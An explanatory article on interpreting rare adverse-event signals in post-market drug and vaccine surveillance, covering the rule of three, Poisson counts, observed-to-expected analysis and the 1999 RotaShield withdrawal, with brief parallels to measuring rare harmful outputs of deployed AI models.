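# Interpreting rare adverse-event signals in early post-market surveillance data

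## Why rare harms appear only after release

Post-market surveillance is the monitoring of a product's safety after its release. Drug regulators call it pharmacovigilance. Its modern form dates from the 1960s. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and governments responded by setting up systems to collect reports of suspected harm. Companies that release AI models to very large numbers of people now have a similar job. In both fields the hardest decisions come early, when there are only a few reports of serious harm and nobody can yet tell whether the product contributed to it.

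Trials before release detect common harms well but often miss rare ones, mainly because the trials are small. Most new drugs go on sale after a few thousand patients have taken them, according to *Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010), a handbook from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). Larger and longer trials would reveal more, but patients would wait longer for drugs that work. Adding participants also would not fix other differences between trials and ordinary use. Investigators select their patients, watch them closely, measure mainly whether the drug works, and stop before slow harms such as cancer have time to develop. After approval, sicker people take the drug, often alongside other medicines and sometimes for conditions that nobody studied.

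### The rule of three

A short calculation shows how little a clean trial rules out. Suppose $n$ people take a product, each with the same independent chance $p$ of a particular harm, and none of them suffers it. The probability of that result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5 percent gives the largest risk that the result leaves reasonably open:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

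$$\ln(1-p) \approx -p \ \text{ for small } p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 3/n$$

Under the rule of three, if no events occur among $n$ people, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and applied it to published series of keyhole operations. No patient in any of the series had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The results were still compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

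If 10,000 people receive a vaccine in a trial and none develops a certain nerve disorder, the upper bound on the risk is 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. If 5 million people then receive the vaccine, the trial result is compatible with anything from no cases to about 1,500. The bound is higher for subgroups. If only 500 of the participants were over 80, the risk for that age group could be as high as 6 in 1,000.

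The arithmetic is the same for an AI model. A developer who runs 100,000 test conversations and finds none in which the model encourages self-harm can put the risk below 3 in 100,000 conversations. At 10 million conversations a day, the model could still encourage self-harm in up to 300 of them. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, which is seldom true.

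The same rule also gives the number of people a study needs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm, which is $3/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the harm affects any one person. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*, a study of a herbal drug, started from an earlier finding that 0.079 percent of patients had a reaction. At that rate, about 3,800 participants would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one reaction, but the study planned for 20,000 in order to measure the rate as well. A harm that affects one person in 100,000 would require 300,000 participants for the same chance of seeing a case.

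The bound is a worst case and a poor estimate of the actual risk. A drug with no liver failures among 300 patients has a bound of 1 in 100, and a drug with none among 3,000 has a bound of 1 in 1,000, but the less tested drug may well be safer. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that using such bounds in later decisions for the sake of caution can make those decisions worse. They prefer to combine the zero with other knowledge about the risk.

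The rule also doesn't help when the harm occurs in people who never used the product. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculates that finding no liver problems among 1,250 patients would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver events in a group of that size, so they added a comparison group. In most surveillance, too, the count is above zero and some of the cases would have happened without the product.

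### Events, reactions, alarms and signals

Some harms that follow use of a product are coincidental, so safety specialists distinguish adverse events from adverse reactions. An adverse event is any harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. For example, a broken leg in the week after a flu shot is an adverse event. An adverse reaction is an adverse event that the product caused, or that someone reasonably suspects it of causing.

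A statistical alarm is a count or score that has crossed a preset threshold. Alarms exist because there are too many reports to read. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was processing about 6 million adverse event reports a year when it began to merge its databases in March 2026. A signal is information that suggests a new or changed causal link and is strong enough to justify investigation. An alarm may never become a signal, for instance if a reviewer finds that six reports describe the same patient. A signal can also arise without an alarm. CIOMS gives the example of about three cases of a reaction that almost never occurs otherwise. Investigators may verify the signal, refute it or leave it undecided.

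Official usage of "signal" is looser than this. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) uses the term "signal of disproportionate reporting" for a purely statistical alarm, before staff have decided whether to look further.

### Waiting for reports and searching records

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is the main American example of spontaneous reporting, which relies on people to submit cases and does not search for unreported ones. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have run it jointly since 1990. Anyone may file a report. According to VAERS's information for medical professionals, clinicians must report certain events, and manufacturers must report every event they learn of.

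Such a system can work quickly. In July 1999 the CDC published 15 VAERS reports of infants whose bowels had become obstructed after RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine, and recommended postponing further doses. Studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants then confirmed the risk, and the vaccine left the market. The physician Jake Scott cites the case as an example of the system working as intended in his CIDRAP opinion piece, *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* (2026).

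The number of reports depends on how willing people are to report. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* warns that media attention can change the count, and that the number of people vaccinated is usually unavailable, so analysts can rarely turn reports into rates. Changes in record-keeping also affect the size of the public files, which grew without any new events in May 2025 when they began to include follow-up reports on cases already listed. In October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced further changes, including a proposal to pay physicians for reporting suspected vaccine injuries. Scott objects that recorded injuries will then rise whether or not real ones do. If the payments go ahead, analysts will not be able to assume that a difference between the counts before and after them reflects a difference in actual injuries.

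Active surveillance searches a defined population for cases. In the Vaccine Safety Datalink, founded in 1990, 11 healthcare organisations supply electronic health records. Researchers can see who received which vaccine, on what date, and what doctors later diagnosed, so a case counts even if nobody suspected the vaccine. Every week, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*, they check whether chosen conditions are more frequent after vaccination than in a comparison group. The National Academies describe using VAERS reports to generate hypotheses and the Datalink to test them. But its coverage is limited. The Datalink held records on about 12 million people in 2021, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Vaccine Safety Datalink Relies on EHR Data From Integrated Health Systems* (2021), so a harm that affects one recipient in a million would produce at most about a dozen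 cases there.

Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, linked national vaccination records to insurance claims for more than 43 million people and analyzed the data month by month, as if the vaccination campaign were still under way. The analysis flagged myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), both before the Korean regulator had acted. It did not flag heart attacks, or a bowel condition that the team had included because vaccines are not thought to cause it. The team chose these conditions knowing what later research had found, so the result is good evidence that the method works but weaker evidence of how well it would detect a harm that nobody had thought to list.

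### What chance does to small counts

Suppose a vaccine has reached so many people that two of them, on average, would develop a certain illness in the following month even if the vaccine did nothing. Two is the expected count. The actual count will vary around it, and for rare events that occur independently of one another the Poisson distribution describes how. With an expected count of $\mu$, the probability of exactly $k$ cases is

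$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

For $\mu = 2$ and $k = 4$ this gives $e^{-2} \times 16/24$, or 9 percent. The table compares a vaccine that has no effect with one that doubles the risk, which raises the expected count to four.

| Cases observed | Probability if the vaccine has no effect | Probability if it doubles the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 14.7% |
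| 3 | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 15.6% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 21.5% |

The formula applies only if reports are independent. If a contaminated batch makes several people ill at once, or a news story prompts twenty families to report in the same week, high counts occur more often than the formula predicts.

Suppose six cases appear when two were expected. The p-value is the probability of a count at least that high if the vaccine had no effect, which is 1.7 percent in the table. People often misread it as the probability that the vaccine is harmless. The relative risk is the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people, which here is 3. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95 times in 100. For six cases it runs from 1.1 to 6.5, which includes both a trivial excess and a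 very serious one. With one fewer case, the relative risk would be 2.5, the p-value would be 5.3 percent, and the interval would run from 0.8 to 5.8, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

None of these figures establishes a cause. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) point out in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that small relative risks are especially easy to explain by some unmeasured difference between users and non-users.

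An alarm threshold can produce false alarms or miss real harms. If staff raise an alarm at six cases, a vaccine with no effect will trigger a false alarm 1.7 percent of the time, so a programme that watches 1,000 harmless pairings of product and illness will get about 17 false alarms. A vaccine that doubles the risk will stay below six cases 78.5 percent of the time, so its harm will be missed that often. The remaining 21.5 percent is the test's power. Lowering the threshold to four cases reduces missed harms to 43 percent but raises false alarms to 14 percent. The European Medicines Agency describes the same trade-off in practice, with low thresholds overwhelming reviewers and taking time away from real problems, and high ones delaying or preventing the discovery of a reaction.

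Early surveillance is difficult mainly because a real excess and a coincidence can produce the same count. Four cases are only about twice as likely if the vaccine doubles the risk as if it has no effect. If five of 100 vaccine-illness pairings like the one in the table involve a real doubling and the other 95 involve no effect, about ten of the 100 will show exactly four cases. On average, one of those ten will be a real harm, but the count alone isn't enough to identify it. With ten times the exposure, the expected counts would be 20 and 40, and a threshold of 30 would misclassify fewer than 5 percent of vaccines of either type. But getting those data by waiting requires ten times as many people to take the vaccine.

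AI developers face the same difficulty, with worse information about outcomes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluations of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models process daily. Its method partly addresses this gap by estimating the small probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolating from the riskiest queries to a much larger number. Its misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. The method predicts what a model will write, but developers mostly cannot see whether a person is harmed. They have conversation logs but normally no hospital records or death certificates to link them to, so they depend on complaints, news stories, lawsuits and error-prone automated detectors. Some harms may also build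 up over weeks of use, which no single test conversation would reproduce. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will become psychotic or die by suicide in any given month for reasons unrelated to the product.

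## Comparing the reported count with the count expected by chance

In the example above, the expected count was simply two. For a real product somebody has to work it out, often from rough figures, before a number of reports can mean anything. The usual method is observed-to-expected analysis, which starts with four choices:

1. the event, under a case definition that fits both the reports and the background data;
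2. the risk window, meaning the days after each dose in which a case counts;
3. the exposure, usually the number of doses given by a certain date;
4. the background rate in comparable people who did not receive the product.

With $N$ doses, a window of $w$ days and a background rate of $r$ cases per person-year, the expected count is

$$E = N \times \frac{w}{365} \times r$$

The product of the first two terms is the number of person-years in which a case would have counted. Analysts then divide the observed count $O$ by $E$ and put a 95 percent interval around the ratio. For small counts, they use an exact Poisson interval for the count. Its lower limit is the true average at which $O$ or more cases would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper limit is the average at which $O$ or fewer would occur 2.5 percent of the time. For 11 cases, the limits are 5.5 and 19.7. The textbook shortcut,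 $O \pm 1.96\sqrt{O}$, gives 4.5 to 17.5, which is too low at both ends.

The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, Germany's vaccine regulator, explains its threshold in *How does observed versus expected analysis work*. If the lower limit of the observed-to-expected ratio is 1 or more, staff treat the result as a safety signal, which at that stage is only a statistical alarm, and analyse it further.

Analysts should make the four choices before they look at when the cases began. Suppose three cases all start on day 4. An analyst who then picks a window of days 3 to 5 keeps all three cases but cuts the expected count to three-sevenths of its value for a full week. This can make a harmless vaccine look dangerous.

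### RotaShield in July 1999

American infants began receiving RotaShield by mouth at 2, 4 and 6 months of age in the autumn of 1998. By July 7, 1999, VAERS held 15 reports, all of intussusception, in which one segment of bowel slides into the next and blocks it. X-rays had confirmed every case. Eight of the infants needed surgery, and all 15 recovered.

CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) gives every input to the formula. The manufacturer, Wyeth, estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses by June 1. Hospital discharge records from New York for 1991 to 1997, before the vaccine existed, gave a background rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years. The risk window was one week.

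$$E = 1{,}500{,}000 \times \frac{7}{365} \times \frac{51}{100{,}000} \approx 14.7$$

CDC gave the expected count as 14 to 16, but the 15 reports include cases that the calculation leaves out. Three infants fell ill 14, 29 and 59 days after a dose, outside the window, and one of the remaining 12 had received the vaccine after June 1, when the dose count stops. That leaves 11 cases from the same doses and the same days as the expected count, so 11 is the figure to compare with 14.7.

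The reported count of 11 divided by the expected count of 14.7 is 0.75, with an exact interval from 0.37 to 1.34. This is far from an alarm under the German rule. CDC acknowledged that the count was in the expected range but still recommended postponement.

### Correcting for cases that nobody reported

CDC's main reason for distrusting the comparison was that its two halves came from very different sources. New York's hospitals recorded nearly every infant they admitted, whereas VAERS held only the cases that somebody had sent in. If reporting completeness is $c$, the true count is about $O/c$, and it exceeds the expected count whenever

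$$c < \frac{O}{E} = \frac{11}{14.7} \approx 75\%$$

So the reassuring result depended on VAERS having received at least three-quarters of the real cases.

| Reporting completeness | Estimated true count | Ratio to expected | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | 0.75 | 0.37 to 1.3 |
| 75% | 15 | 1.0 | 0.50 to 1.8 |
| 50% | 22 | 1.5 | 0.75 to 2.7 |
| 12% | 92 | 6.2 | 3.1 to 11 |

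Below about 37 percent completeness the whole interval lies above 1, and the same 11 reports would raise an alarm.

There was little reason to expect that 75 percent of cases would be reported. *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events* (Rosenthal and Chen, 1995), which CDC cited, compared reporting rates with rates from published studies. VAERS had received 68 percent of the cases of paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine, but under 1 percent of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Even if reporting were as complete as it was for polio, a paralysing disease that few doctors would overlook, the 11 reports would represent about 16 cases.

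Later estimates for other serious events are mostly lower. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, divided VAERS reporting rates by rates from the Vaccine Safety Datalink. By this measure, VAERS captured between 13 and 76 percent of anaphylaxis cases, depending on the vaccine, and between 12 and 64 percent of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse. The 12 percent in the table is the estimate for the 2012–13 flu vaccine. Some of these estimates are uncertain. The 64 percent, for example, is for a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) and relies on a Datalink rate calculated from a single case.

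For RotaShield, *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) used capture-recapture to estimate that VAERS reporting was 47 percent complete. In this method, if an independent study finds 100 cases and 47 of them are also in VAERS, then VAERS probably holds about 47 percent of all cases, provided that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. The analysis covered 84 cases with onset up to June 1999. Forty-seven percent of 84 is about 39, far more than the 15 reports VAERS held on July 7, so the estimate must include reports that arrived after the publicity, and completeness was lower on the day CDC made its decision.

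The correction is weak because an analyst who is free to assume any reporting completeness between 12 and 100 percent can get any answer from no excess to a sixfold excess. *Observed Versus Expected Analysis*, a critique of the method, adds that the exposure, the background rate and the risk window may also be wrong when a safety problem is new. In July 1999, the correction could establish that 11 reports against an expected 14.7 were no evidence of safety, but it could not show harm, so CDC needed other evidence.

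### The other evidence CDC had

The timing of the cases was suspicious. All 12 infants who fell ill within a week of vaccination did so between day 3 and day 7, 11 of them by day 5. People report illnesses more readily when they occur soon after vaccination, which could explain a surplus in the first week. But that tendency would also have produced cases on days 1 and 2, and there were none. A delay of a few days makes sense for a live virus that has to multiply in the gut.

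Thirteen of the 15 cases followed the first of the three doses. The Los Angeles Times' *After Decades, Developing World Is Still Waiting for a Vital Vaccine* (2004) reports that about 650,000 children received the 1.5 million doses, so about 43 percent were first doses. If the vaccine had no effect, six or seven of the 15 cases should have followed a first dose. The true expected number is probably lower, because infants take the first dose at about 2 months, and *Epidemiology of intussusception in sub-Saharan Africa* notes that the natural incidence climbs steeply between 2 and 6 months.

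VAERS's history made it harder to believe that the RotaShield cases were coincidences. In the previous eight years, it had received only four reports of intussusception after any other vaccine, according to CDC's 2004 look-back, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. About 4 million children are born in the United States each year, and most get vaccines at 2, 4 and 6 months. At New York's background rate, roughly 100 of them a year would develop intussusception by chance in the week after a visit. Doctors and parents had evidently almost never reported these cases. If the RotaShield cases were also due to chance, reporting must have improved more than a hundredfold. Some improvement was likely, because the package insert listed intussusception as a possible reaction and asked for reports, but such a large increase would be surprising.

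The insert mentioned intussusception because of the trials. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants (5.0 per 10,000) had developed it, against one of 4,633 in the comparison groups (2.2 per 10,000). With only six cases, a vaccine with no effect would produce a split at least that unfavourable about 39 percent of the time. The imbalance was weak evidence, but three of the five vaccinated infants had fallen ill about a week after a dose. Because of the trial cases, safety staff had named this harm before the vaccine went on sale, rather than picking it out afterwards from hundreds of possible illnesses. This made the risk of a false alarm from watching many pairings at once much smaller.

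In June CDC asked for data from Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, a health system that was already following vaccinated infants. Its records showed a rate of 314 per 100,000 infant-years in the week after a dose, against 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. After adjustment for age, the relative risk was 5.7, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50. The interval is wide because the rate of 314 comes from one infant. Kaiser's data may also have repeated cases already in VAERS. Its three vaccinated cases began 3, 15 and 58 days after a dose, and VAERS listed Californian infants whose cases began after 3, 14 and 59 days.

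Minnesota's health department searched hospitals for cases and found 18, five of them in vaccinated infants. Three of the five had fallen ill within a week of a dose, a rate of 292 per 100,000 infant-years, which was close to Kaiser's. At New York's background rate, 0.52 cases would be expected within a week of the doses given in Minnesota. The ratio of observed to expected cases is therefore 5.7, with an exact interval from 1.2 to 17. That would count as an alarm, but it depends on applying New York's rate to Minnesota, and CDC judged that neither study was large enough to establish a difference. The search also showed underreporting, because the 15 VAERS reports came from seven other states and so included none of Minnesota's five vaccinated cases.

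None of this was conclusive, and CDC said so. What worried it was that three sources with different weaknesses pointed the same way.

### Postponement and withdrawal

On July 16, 1999, CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until November. The timing made this an unusually cheap precaution. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, mostly in winter, and in most of the country the season was still four to six months away. Larger studies would report within several months. An infant who waited until November would lose little protection, while continued vaccination could have caused more obstructions in the meantime. In December the same evidence would have posed a harder choice, because each month of delay would have left infants unprotected while the virus was spreading. (General rules for acting on incomplete evidence come later.)

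Reports then increased sharply. By the end of the year, VAERS had 112 reports of illnesses that began before mid-August, and reviewers confirmed 98 of the cases it received. *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine* (2001) found that 60 of the confirmed cases had started within a week of vaccination, compared with the 7 to 16 expected by chance. Publicity mostly brought in confirmed cases that doctors had not previously reported, although it can inflate a count.

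Wyeth withdrew the vaccine on October 15, according to the FDA (1999), and a week later CDC's outside vaccine advisers ended their recommendation. Two studies that CDC had started in June settled whether the vaccine caused intussusception. One compared 429 infants with intussusception to 1,763 matched infants and found the risk 37 times higher on days 3 to 7 after a first dose (confidence interval 13 to 110). The other followed 463,277 children in managed care and found it 30 times higher.

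A thirtyfold increase in a rare event over a few days is still a small absolute risk. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, the published report of the matched study, estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants. Experts at a September 2001 workshop settled on about 1 in 10,000, according to Peter and Myers's summary. At that rate, there would have been about 65 extra cases among the 650,000 vaccinated children, but the July count had shown no excess. The Los Angeles Times later reported a federal estimate of 1 in 30,000 doses. At 2.3 doses per child, that is about 1 in 13,000 children, which is much closer to the workshop's estimate.

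Some researchers thought that even this overstated the harm. Pink Sheet's *Wyeth Will Not Reintroduce RotaShield; NIAID Study Says Risk Is Low* (2001) covered a government study suggesting that vaccinated infants had fewer obstructions later on, which might offset the early excess. The vaccine would then mainly have brought forward cases that were going to happen anyway. But CDC's look-back cites evidence that vaccinated and unvaccinated infants in the managed-care group had the same risk from three weeks after vaccination onwards. If the vaccine had mainly brought cases forward, the vaccinated infants should have had a lower risk in that period.

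### The dispute over what withdrawal cost

Even for the United States, the benefits of withdrawal are debatable. The National Academies' *Case Study of a Mitigation-Selection Decision* reconstructed the choice largely from what people knew in late 1999. It estimated 15 deaths a year with the vaccine in use, about ten from rotavirus and five or six from obstructions that the vaccine had caused, and 30 without it, all from rotavirus. It also estimated 18,300 cases of hospitalisation or similar severe illness a year with the vaccine and 55,000 without it. The ranges around the two death estimates overlap, but keeping the vaccine looks better on the central figures.

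Officials considered public confidence in vaccination as well as deaths. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), which drew on meeting transcripts and interviews with former CDC officials and advisers, found that this concern strongly shaped the decision. Several unrelated vaccine controversies were under way at the time. If keeping RotaShield had led some parents to refuse measles vaccine as well, the National Academies' comparison would have missed that harm, and nobody has measured how large it would have been.

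Rotavirus was killing about 600,000 young children a year, nearly all in poorer countries. In *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, CDC said that the American decision might not apply where the disease was more deadly, but no such country adopted the vaccine. The Los Angeles Times reported that health officials in Africa and Asia feared the political consequences of accepting a product that a rich country had discarded. The bioethicist Charles Weijer, quoted in VAX's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*, called it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard where 1 child in 200 dies of rotavirus.

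His figure of one in 200 means 50 deaths per 10,000 children. Even if the vaccine prevented only half of those deaths, and every obstruction it caused (about one per 10,000 children) was fatal because surgery was unavailable, it would still save 25 lives for each death it caused.

It is much harder to estimate how many deaths the withdrawal caused. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, write that a vaccine might have prevented most of the roughly 500,000 rotavirus deaths a year in Africa and Asia. But RotaShield sold for $38 a dose, and no programme existed to buy it for those countries, so many of the deaths would have occurred even if it had stayed on the American market. The clearer harm was the delay before new vaccines were licensed, which took another eight years of research according to *Rotavirus Vaccines*. Their makers had to run trials large enough to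 reveal a risk of the size that RotaShield's trials had missed, with more than 140,000 children in total.

### How background rates go wrong

The choice of background rate mattered as much as the number of reports. CDC based its expected count of 14.7 on one state's hospital records. The National Academies collected published estimates for the mid-1990s, which ranged from 18 to 56 hospitalisations per 100,000 infants. At a rate of 18, the expected count drops to 5.2. Eleven reports are then 2.1 times the expected number, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.8, which is a signal even without correcting for missing reports.

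Age is the most common source of error. New York's rate covered the whole first year of life, but infants took their first dose at about 2 months, when intussusception is less common. The expected count of 14.7 was therefore probably too high. Age can also make a very large difference in adults. Li, Ostropolets and colleagues (2021) calculated rates of 15 conditions from the records of 127 million people in eight countries in *Characterising the background incidence rates of adverse events of special interest*. In one American database, the heart attack rate rose from 28 per 100,000 person-years among men aged 18 to 34 to 1,400 among men over 85, while the anaphylaxis rate fell from 78 among boys aged 6 to 17 to 8 among the oldest men. An average rate for all ages would be badly wrong for a vaccine given mainly in nursing homes.

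The expected count depends on the database used, even after matching on age and sex, because databases differ in whom they cover and what they record. Among women aged 65 to 74, the same study found 387 cases of deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg) per 100,000 person-years in a British database and 1,443 in an American one for people on low incomes. The British database holds general practice records but no hospital admissions, which may explain part of the gap. Suppose a million women of that age receive a vaccine and 600 develop a clot within 28 days. The vaccine seems to double the risk if we use the British rate, which gives about 300 expected cases, but seems to prevent clots if we use the American rate, which gives about 1,100.

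In *Factors Influencing Background Incidence Rate Calculation*, Ostropolets, Li and colleagues (2022) varied one choice at a time in calculating background rates. Rates differed up to 1,000-fold between age groups and up to 100-fold between databases. The day on which counting starts also mattered. Recorded rates were 27 times higher in the two days after a visit to a doctor than in two days counted from January 1, presumably because people go to doctors when they are ill and doctors then record diagnoses. Over 28 days, the difference was only 1.4 times. Vaccination is often a medical visit too, so a background rate counted from an arbitrary date can make a harmless vaccine look dangerous, especially over a short window.

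Coding practices also matter because a patient who had Guillain-Barré syndrome two years ago may receive the same diagnosis code again at a check-up and be wrongly counted as a new case. When the team searched each patient's entire history for earlier diagnoses, the rate for this condition fell by 41 percent. Season had only a minor effect by comparison, though some conditions varied through the year. The choice of year can also matter, since some databases recorded fewer events in 2020, during the pandemic, than in the years before.

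The health of people who choose vaccination can bias the comparison in either direction. People often put off vaccination when they feel ill, so the recently vaccinated can be healthier than average, which can hide a real harm. In these databases, however, people who had a flu vaccine had rates 1.41 times those of the general population. Many probably got the vaccine because they had a chronic illness, and chronically ill patients had about twice the rates of everyone else.

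Together, these errors can produce many false signals. In *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2021) tested the method on 93 outcomes that vaccines could not plausibly cause, using data on two kinds of flu vaccine and the shingles and HPV vaccines from four American databases. A sound test at the usual threshold would flag about 5 percent of these outcomes. The simplest comparison flagged between 30 and 100 percent, depending on the vaccine and the database. Adjusting for age and sex helped in places, but 12 of 13 adjusted analyses still flagged at least 40 percent. When the team added simulated cases to raise the risk by between 1.5 and 4 times, the method missed at most 20 percent of the simulated effects.

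Medical records therefore tend to push the ratio up, while missing reports push it down in a system like VAERS. A ratio of 1.5 from insurance claims may not indicate harm, and a vaccine that does cause harm may have a ratio of 0.75 in spontaneous reports. Empirical calibration can partly correct the bias in medical records. Analysts run the same comparison on many outcomes that the vaccine cannot cause, measure how far those ratios stray from 1, and adjust the ratio and interval for the outcome of interest accordingly. If the outcomes that the vaccine cannot cause routinely have ratios of 1.5, a ratio of 1.5 for the outcome of interest is no longer treated as a signal. In the team's tests, calibration reduced false alarms to about the intended 5 percent, but it also made the method miss more of the simulated harms.

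## What a count within the range of chance leaves open

RotaTeq, a successor to RotaShield, went on sale in the United States in 2006. Researchers used the Vaccine Safety Datalink to check it for the same harm, intussusception. They found one case in the week after 309,844 first doses, compared with the 0.8 expected from the background rate. In their abstract, reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Risk of Intussusception & Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccine (US Infants)* (2012), they concluded that the vaccine had not increased the risk. But the confidence interval for the observed-to-expected ratio ran from 0.03 to 6.75, so the data were also compatible with a risk nearly seven times the background rate.

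The FDA was concerned that the American studies were too small, so it started a larger one. In *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants*, Yih, Lieu and colleagues (2013) compared the first week after vaccination with the fourth to sixth weeks in the same infants, adjusting for age. They estimated that the first dose multiplied that first week's risk by 9.1 (confidence interval 2.2 to 39) and caused about 11 extra cases per million infants, roughly a tenth of RotaShield's excess. The estimate was based on only eight cases, five in the first week and three later, and the increase was no longer statistically significant when the team combined several unfavourable assumptions. But an Australian study had already found about five times the expected number of cases.

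If the true excess is 11 per million, the Datalink researchers should have expected about 4.3 cases and had a 7 percent chance of seeing one or none. They were somewhat unlucky, but their mistake was to report a count near the number expected with no excess as if it showed no effect.

### What the upper confidence limit excludes

A null result here means a count that raises no alarm. It excludes relative risks above $U$, the upper confidence limit of the observed-to-expected ratio. With $E$ expected cases among $N$ people or doses, the largest excess still compatible with the data is

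$$\text{extra cases per million} = (U-1)\times\frac{E}{N}\times 1{,}000{,}000$$

For RotaTeq, $U$ was 6.75 and $E$ was about 0.83 before rounding, which gives an upper limit of 15 extra cases per million first doses, or one in 65,000. The later estimate of 11 per million is below that limit. So the Datalink data had correctly excluded a risk as large as RotaShield's, although the abstract's conclusion was probably wrong.

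Relative and absolute limits can give very different impressions. Suppose a million people receive a vaccine, and the observed count for each of three illnesses equals the expected count.

| Expected and observed cases | Largest relative risk not excluded | Largest excess not excluded, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 15 | 1.6 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.06 | 64 |

The result for the commonest illness looks the most reassuring as a ratio, but it leaves room for the most extra cases.

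The length of the risk window also matters. RotaTeq's trial found a relative risk of 1.6 over the 42 days after any dose, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4. As Yih and colleagues point out, a relative risk of 9.1 confined to one week averages about 2.3 over six weeks ($1 + 8.1/6$), which is well inside that interval.

The limit accounts only for chance, so analysts also have to divide $U$ by the proportion of cases that are reported. With five reports against five expected in a million doses, they could exclude a relative risk above 2.3 if every case was reported, but only one above 4.7 if half were. The largest excess they could not exclude rises from 7 to 18 cases per million doses. For RotaShield, the uncorrected limit of 1.34 would have wrongly ruled out a real harm.

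Mahaux, Bauchau and Van Holle, in *Pharmacoepidemiological considerations in observed-to-expected analyses for vaccines*, recommend plotting the conclusion for every plausible combination of reporting completeness and background rate, so that readers can judge which combination is believable. In their invented example, the true count is below the expected count only if more than 95 percent of cases were reported. With two other published background rates, that threshold drops to 62 and 18 percent.

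### How much a small count could have detected

Before the data arrive, analysts can calculate the power to detect an excess of a given size. The next table assumes a single look at the data, complete reporting and an expected count known exactly. The alarm threshold is the smallest count that a harmless product would reach no more than 5 percent of the time. Repeated looks require higher thresholds, as a later section explains.

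| Expected count | Alarm threshold | False-alarm probability | Power, relative risk 1.5 | Power, relative risk 2 | Power, relative risk 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9% | 7% | 14% | 57% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2% | 22% | 54% | 99.5% |
| 15 | 23 | 3.3% | 49% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Take an expected count of 1 and a relative risk of 2. A harmless product would produce three or more cases 8.0 percent of the time, which is too often, and four or more 1.9 percent of the time, so the threshold is four. If the product doubles the risk, the average count is 2, and the probability of reaching four is

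$$1 - e^{-2}\left(1 + 2 + \frac{2^2}{2} + \frac{2^3}{6}\right) = 1 - 0.857 = 14\%$$

Six times out of seven, then, a product that doubles the risk would raise no alarm.

Reaching 80 percent power takes an expected count of about 30 for a relative risk of 1.5, about 9 for a doubling and about 1.7 for a fourfold risk. Expected counts grow in proportion to exposure, so the exposure has to grow by these factors:

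| Expected count now | Relative risk 1.5 | Relative risk 2 | Relative risk 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 times | 9 times | 1.7 times |
| 5 | 6 times | 1.8 times | already enough |
| 15 | 2 times | already enough | already enough |

An approximation covers other sizes of risk. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the average. To keep false alarms at 5 percent and power at 80 percent, the square roots of the two average counts must be $(1.645 + 0.84)/2 \approx 1.24$ apart, so for a relative risk $R$

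$$E \approx \left(\frac{1.24}{\sqrt{R}-1}\right)^2$$

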